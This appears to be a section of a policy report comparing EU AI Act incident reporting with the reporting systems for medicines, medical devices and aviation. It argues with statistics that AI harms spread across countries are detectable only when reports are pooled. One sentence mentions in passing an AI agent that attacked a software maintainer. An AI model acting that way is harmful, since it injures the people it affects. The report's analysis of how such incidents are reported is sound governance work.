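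The European Union's *Directive 2010/84/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) changed this to simplify reporting. Companies and national authorities now report only to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The database then forwards each company's report to the country where the reaction occurred. The system started on 22 November 2017, and The Pharmaceutical Journal expected it to reduce duplicated work and improve the detection of safety problems.

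Medical devices and aircraft have different rules about place than medicines do. All three systems can pool cases that look isolated in each country, but rules on AI incidents rarely do this.

### Medicines: the country is one field on the form

The standard electronic report on a drug reaction has separate fields for the country where the reaction occurred and the reporter's country. If a company enters the wrong country, the report still reaches the database, so the problem is small. But an AI provider that misjudges where an incident "occurred" under Article 73 may send its only report to the wrong authority.

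Article 107 of the current European Union directive also covers foreign cases. It gives companies 15 days to report serious suspected reactions from anywhere in the world, though they have to report non-serious ones only from within the EU. EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports in 2025, and 1,123,683 of them (64%) came from outside the European Economic Area, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Article 73 has no similar rule, so if a recruitment tool on sale in both Germany and Brazil fails in Brazil, it does not require the provider to tell anyone in Europe.

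A "reasonable possibility" that the medicine caused the reaction is enough to require a report, a slightly lower threshold than the AI Act's "reasonable likelihood". Reports must also cover medication errors, misuse and abuse, whereas the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 leaves out harm from users' own unexpected errors. Patients can report directly to their national authority, which must send serious cases to EudraVigilance within 15 days.

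National authorities have divided 1,695 active substances among themselves, so that one country monitors the reports on each. The lead country therefore depends on the substance, whereas under data protection law it is the country where the company has its head office. EMA monitors medicines that the EU has authorised centrally. In 2025, a committee of European safety experts assessed 60 signals, meaning possible new risks that deserve investigation. About 85% of the signals were based partly on EudraVigilance data, and 26 of the 60 had led to new information for patients and doctors by the end of the year.

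Drug companies found much less in the same data. From February 2018, a pilot scheme had them monitor EudraVigilance for selected substances. By December 2025 they had sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators confirmed one, and the EU ended the scheme. Companies also report risks in their periodic safety reviews, so they know of more risks than this count shows. The pilot's result is still a reason not to rely on AI providers alone to look for patterns in pooled AI reports.

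A second pool, the World Health Organization (WHO) database VigiBase, collects reports from more than 160 countries. WHO began its drug-monitoring programme in 1968, after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in many countries. EMA has regularly sent European reports to WHO since 2017, according to its *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. It sent 658,743 in 2025.

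By the end of that year, VigiBase held 42.4 million reports, or 39.5 million without duplicates, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, 43.7% came from the Americas and only 1.6% from the WHO's African region, which has about one in seven of the world's people. Pooling reports in a shared database does not make up for low reporting in some countries.

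The EU is replacing the 2001 directive. The European Commission (2023) proposed a new one that keeps the shared database. Cooke, EMA's executive director, has written that the EU institutions have reached political agreement on the reform.

### Medical devices: reporting a rise in minor incidents

The AI Act most closely resembles the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Article 87 of that regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two if it involves a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers are supposed to file in Eudamed, an EU database that will automatically pass each report to the member state where the incident occurred. Parts of Eudamed became compulsory in May 2026, but incident reporting was not one of them, so manufacturers still had to file with national authorities.

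Unlike the AI Act, Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. They measure the increase against the rate they had predicted.

Suppose a company expects 400 false alarms a month from its heart monitors across Europe and gets 480. So large a rise would almost never happen by chance, so the company may have to report it even though nobody has been seriously hurt. In a country with a twentieth of the monitors, the same percentage rise would mean 24 false alarms instead of 20. A count of 24 or more would happen by chance about one month in five, so that country's authority would have no reason to react.

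A similar rule for AI could have covered the slightly biased recruitment software in the twenty-country example. Article 72 of the AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on the systems' performance after sale, but not to report trends. Under the device rule, the manufacturer predicts the normal rate and picks the statistical method, so a company that predicts many false alarms will rarely have to report a rise. An AI version would have the same weakness.

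Under Article 89, when clusters of serious incidents occur in several member states, the national authorities must coordinate their assessments and, when necessary, appoint one of them to lead. Unless they agree otherwise, the lead is the authority in the country where the manufacturer has its registered office. If that office is outside the EU, the authorities have to agree on a lead. The other authorities can still assess the device themselves and take their own measures without waiting for the lead.

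Article 90 requires the Commission and the member states to search the pooled data for trends. The Commission also receives reports of serious incidents under the AI Act, but the Act contains no matching duty to look for patterns in them.

### Aircraft: one country leads and others take part

Aircraft investigators must work with several countries after almost every international crash. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules for their inquiries in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where the accident happened leads the inquiry and must notify the other countries with a connection to the aircraft. Each of these countries may appoint a representative, who can visit the scene, examine the wreckage and see the evidence.

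| Country | Connection to the aircraft | Role in the inquiry | Closest match for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | The accident happened on its territory. | Leads | The country of the computer that the agent entered |
| State of Registry | It registered the aircraft. | Sends a representative, and leads if the accident was on the high seas | None. Some governments register AI systems, but no register ties a running agent to one country. |
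| State of the Operator | The airline has its main place of business there. | Sends a representative | The country of the company that ran the agent |
| State of Design | The company responsible for the design is there. | Sends a representative | The country where the provider developed the model |
| State of Manufacture | The company responsible for final assembly is there. | Sends a representative | Often the same country as the design |

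When an aircraft accident happens on the high seas, or investigators cannot establish that it happened in any country's territory, the country that registered the aircraft leads the inquiry. France did so after an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. An equivalent rule would be useful for the AI agent that attacked a software maintainer from an unknown place, but it would need a register that does not exist.

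Annex 13 also requires the state of registry or the state of the operator to tell a country about a serious incident on its territory if that country does not know about it. A similar rule for AI would have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. But the American government would first have had to learn of it from OpenAI, so the rule would work only alongside a duty on developers to report to their own government.

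Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the benefit of giving the designing country a place in each inquiry. The first aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Indonesia and Ethiopia each led one inquiry. American investigators took part in both because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States, so they could compare the evidence directly.

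The same crashes show the risk of leaving decisions to the country that designed the aircraft. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. A country that hosts a large manufacturer has a reason to wait for stronger evidence before acting, and the United States would have the same reason to wait with its AI companies.

### One invented fault, in one country and worldwide

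Crashes are easy to notice, but many AI harms are not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 800 million users worldwide, 5 million of them in one country, and that a fault seriously harms one user in 10 million each month. On average, the fault harms 80 people a month worldwide and one person every two months in that country.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when rare events happen independently. With an average of 0.5 cases a month, the country has no case in 60.7% of months, one case in 30.3% and two in 7.6%. The chance of three or more is 1 − e^−0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125), or about 1.4%. If officials began to worry only after three cases in a month, they would wait almost six years on average.

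Officials in other countries would also mistake chance clusters for local problems. If the 800 million users lived in 160 countries of this size, there would be a 90% chance each month that at least one country had three or more cases. Officials there would look for a local cause, such as a bad update in their own language, and not find one. The next month, the cluster would probably be in another country.

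Real cases also don't come labelled with their cause. People fall ill, take bad advice or harm themselves for many reasons, so officials would see the fault only as an increase in something that already happens. If similar harm from other causes were ten times as common as harm from the fault, the fault would raise the total by only 10%.

| | One country | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 million | 800 million |
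| Cases from other causes each month | 5 | 800 |
| Extra cases from the fault each month | 0.5 | 80 |
| Typical monthly variation by chance (one standard deviation) | 2.2 | 28 |
| Time needed to collect equally strong evidence | 160 months | 1 month |

Worldwide, the count rises from 800 to 880, an increase that chance alone would produce in only about three months in a thousand. In the single country, the average rises from 5 to 5.5, but the monthly count usually varies between two and eight. The country would need more than 13 years of data to match the evidence collected worldwide in one month.

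A single country can detect a fault on its own if the fault is common and the country's records are complete. Australia's national register of joint replacements found that a metal hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy needed replacing unusually often. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in late 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. The register recorded nearly every operation, but no country has a register of harmful chatbot conversations.

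### How many reports go missing

The calculation assumes that every case reaches the authorities, but most drug reactions do not, even after decades of practice. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions, for example in hospitals, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even among studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

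If only 6% of cases in the chatbot example reached the authorities, the world would need almost 17 months instead of one to collect the evidence in the table, and the single country would need more than 200 years. The figure for drugs may not carry over to AI. The reporting rate for chatbots could easily be lower, because drug use is easier to trace when patients usually know which pills they took and doctors can ask about them.

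Public databases of AI incidents are far smaller. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, about one a day, up from 233 in 2024. EudraVigilance received more than 4,800 reports a day. The comparison is rough, since one entry in the AI Incident Database can cover thousands of victims, but it suggests how little anyone could learn by counting the entries.

The databases are also poor sources on location. The AI Incident Database's basic record lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties but has no field for the country. Reviewers have added a country to some records by classifying them under an additional scheme, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any such scheme to the whole database. The OECD's monitor uses only news stories, so it depends on journalists to report where an incident happened. A story about a lawsuit in California may include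 little about where the affected users live.

### Why the reports are missing

Many countries do not require anyone to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that are not home to any developer of the most advanced models. Eight of those countries had no such requirement: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own and relied on EU law. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample had a binding duty to report at the end of July 2026. The study left out the United States and China, so it does not cover California's law.

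Even where there is a duty to report, there may be no suitable body to receive the report. Several countries send AI reports through channels built for other purposes. South Korea has a general AI law, but its only reporting rule is voluntary guidance for financial companies, which report to the financial supervisor. India uses its cyber security channel for some AI incidents. Even a serious AI incident may therefore trigger no report if it involves no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment.

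Schwab and colleagues also found that every duty in their sample requires one organisation to report on its own model, service or use of AI. If the same failure appeared in several companies' chatbots, nobody would be responsible for combining the cases. They conclude that a harm visible only in aggregate "has no addressee anywhere in the sample".

Thresholds can also stop reports from reaching a country that has both a duty to report and a body to receive reports. The invented fault harms 80 people a month, but it would never reach California's threshold of 50 victims if each case, or each country's cases, counted separately. Many rules do not define a threshold. Schwab and colleagues found that no country outside the EU and its member states links a defined level of severity to a reporting deadline.

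Doubt about the cause stops people from reporting even when the rules are clear. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why doctors, pharmacists and nurses do not report. In 22 of them, staff thought it nearly impossible to know whether a drug had caused a particular reaction. In 18, they believed that one case would add nothing to medical knowledge. As the arithmetic above shows, they were wrong about that, because pooled evidence is made up of single cases that each prove little.

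Doubt about the cause of harm is probably greater with chatbots than with drugs. A doctor can stop a drug and see whether the symptoms go away, but nobody can repeat a conversation with the same person in the same state of mind. Drug regulators deal with doubt by asking for reports based on suspicion alone and leaving proof for later. The Korean guidance similarly asks financial companies to report when they think an AI incident with wider effects on the financial system may occur.

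In 19 of the 65 studies, health staff also feared that a report could involve them in a lawsuit. An AI provider has more to fear than a nurse, because its report may describe a defect in its own product and thousands of users might sue. Annex 13 addresses this fear by making prevention the sole purpose of an aircraft inquiry and keeping the inquiry separate from any proceedings about blame. Similarly, India's guidelines for a national AI incident database deliberately attach no penalties to reports, according to Schwab and colleagues. Courts will still want the evidence, so such protection reduces the fear but doesn't remove it.

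Each of these causes needs a different remedy. A new duty in Canada would not help if Canadian officials saw only Canadian cases, and a worldwide database would stay empty if companies feared lawsuits. The two most common reasons in the review were that staff did not know what to report or how, found in 56 of the 65 studies, and that they lacked the time or motivation, found in 55.

Providers may also fail to notice harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitoring reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that providers may be unable to detect diffuse harm, in which case only the users who suffer it can report it.

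### Objections to pooling

Pooling spreads sensitive information and creates a target for thieves. After an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor, EMA published instructions on which personal details senders must mask or omit in EudraVigilance reports. Personal details would be harder to remove from chat logs, because users describe their families, jobs and illnesses in their own words. A report could summarise the conversation instead, but then nobody outside the company could check whether the chatbot contributed to the harm. EMA partly protects privacy by publishing combined figures on 4,525 substances and limiting who can see the full reports.

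Privacy protection makes the problem of duplicate reports worse. The same case often reaches a shared database several times, for example from the patient, the doctor and the drug company. Under EMA's reporting rules, a report remains valid even if someone else may already have sent the same case, and EMA (2017) gives guidance on cases that several senders report. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* described companies that downloaded reports from the database, tidied them up and sent them back, creating duplicates. A senior regulator asked them to stop.

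Duplicate reports can make a safe drug look dangerous or distract from a real problem. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, built a program to find them in VigiBase. Of the pairs of reports it flagged, 54% were real duplicates, compared with 41% for an earlier method. It found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test. Patients' initials helped the earlier method, but the new program could not use them because VigiBase no longer contains them.

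AI incidents would produce duplicate reports too. A shocking chatbot answer may appear in a user's complaint, a provider's report, a news story and a lawsuit. The provider could identify many of these duplicates by giving each conversation a number that reveals nothing about the user, which drug regulators cannot do for a patient's illness. This would fail if the user never told the provider about the incident, or if several chatbots had contributed to it.

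A more serious objection is that people far away may use pooled numbers to blame a product without knowing the local facts. A chatbot with 800 million users will attract more reports than one with 8 million, even if it is safer. Countries also differ in how much they report, as Dutch and Romanian data breach notifications show. Panajotovikj and Mestres warn that the differences they found reflect the reporting systems, not differences in patients' health.

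Drug regulators reduce this risk by treating a pattern as a reason to investigate, not as a finding. EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, but most were not strong enough to go further, and only 33 validated signals reached the expert committee for assessment that year.

Each member state also helps to follow up reactions on its territory, for example by asking the patient or doctor for details missing from the first report. A similar system for AI incidents would need someone in each country to do the same, such as by finding out whether a user who became ill had also stopped taking medication. In the eight countries without a reporting duty, it is unclear who would do this. Canada already has a public body that evaluates AI models, but companies do not have to tell it about incidents.
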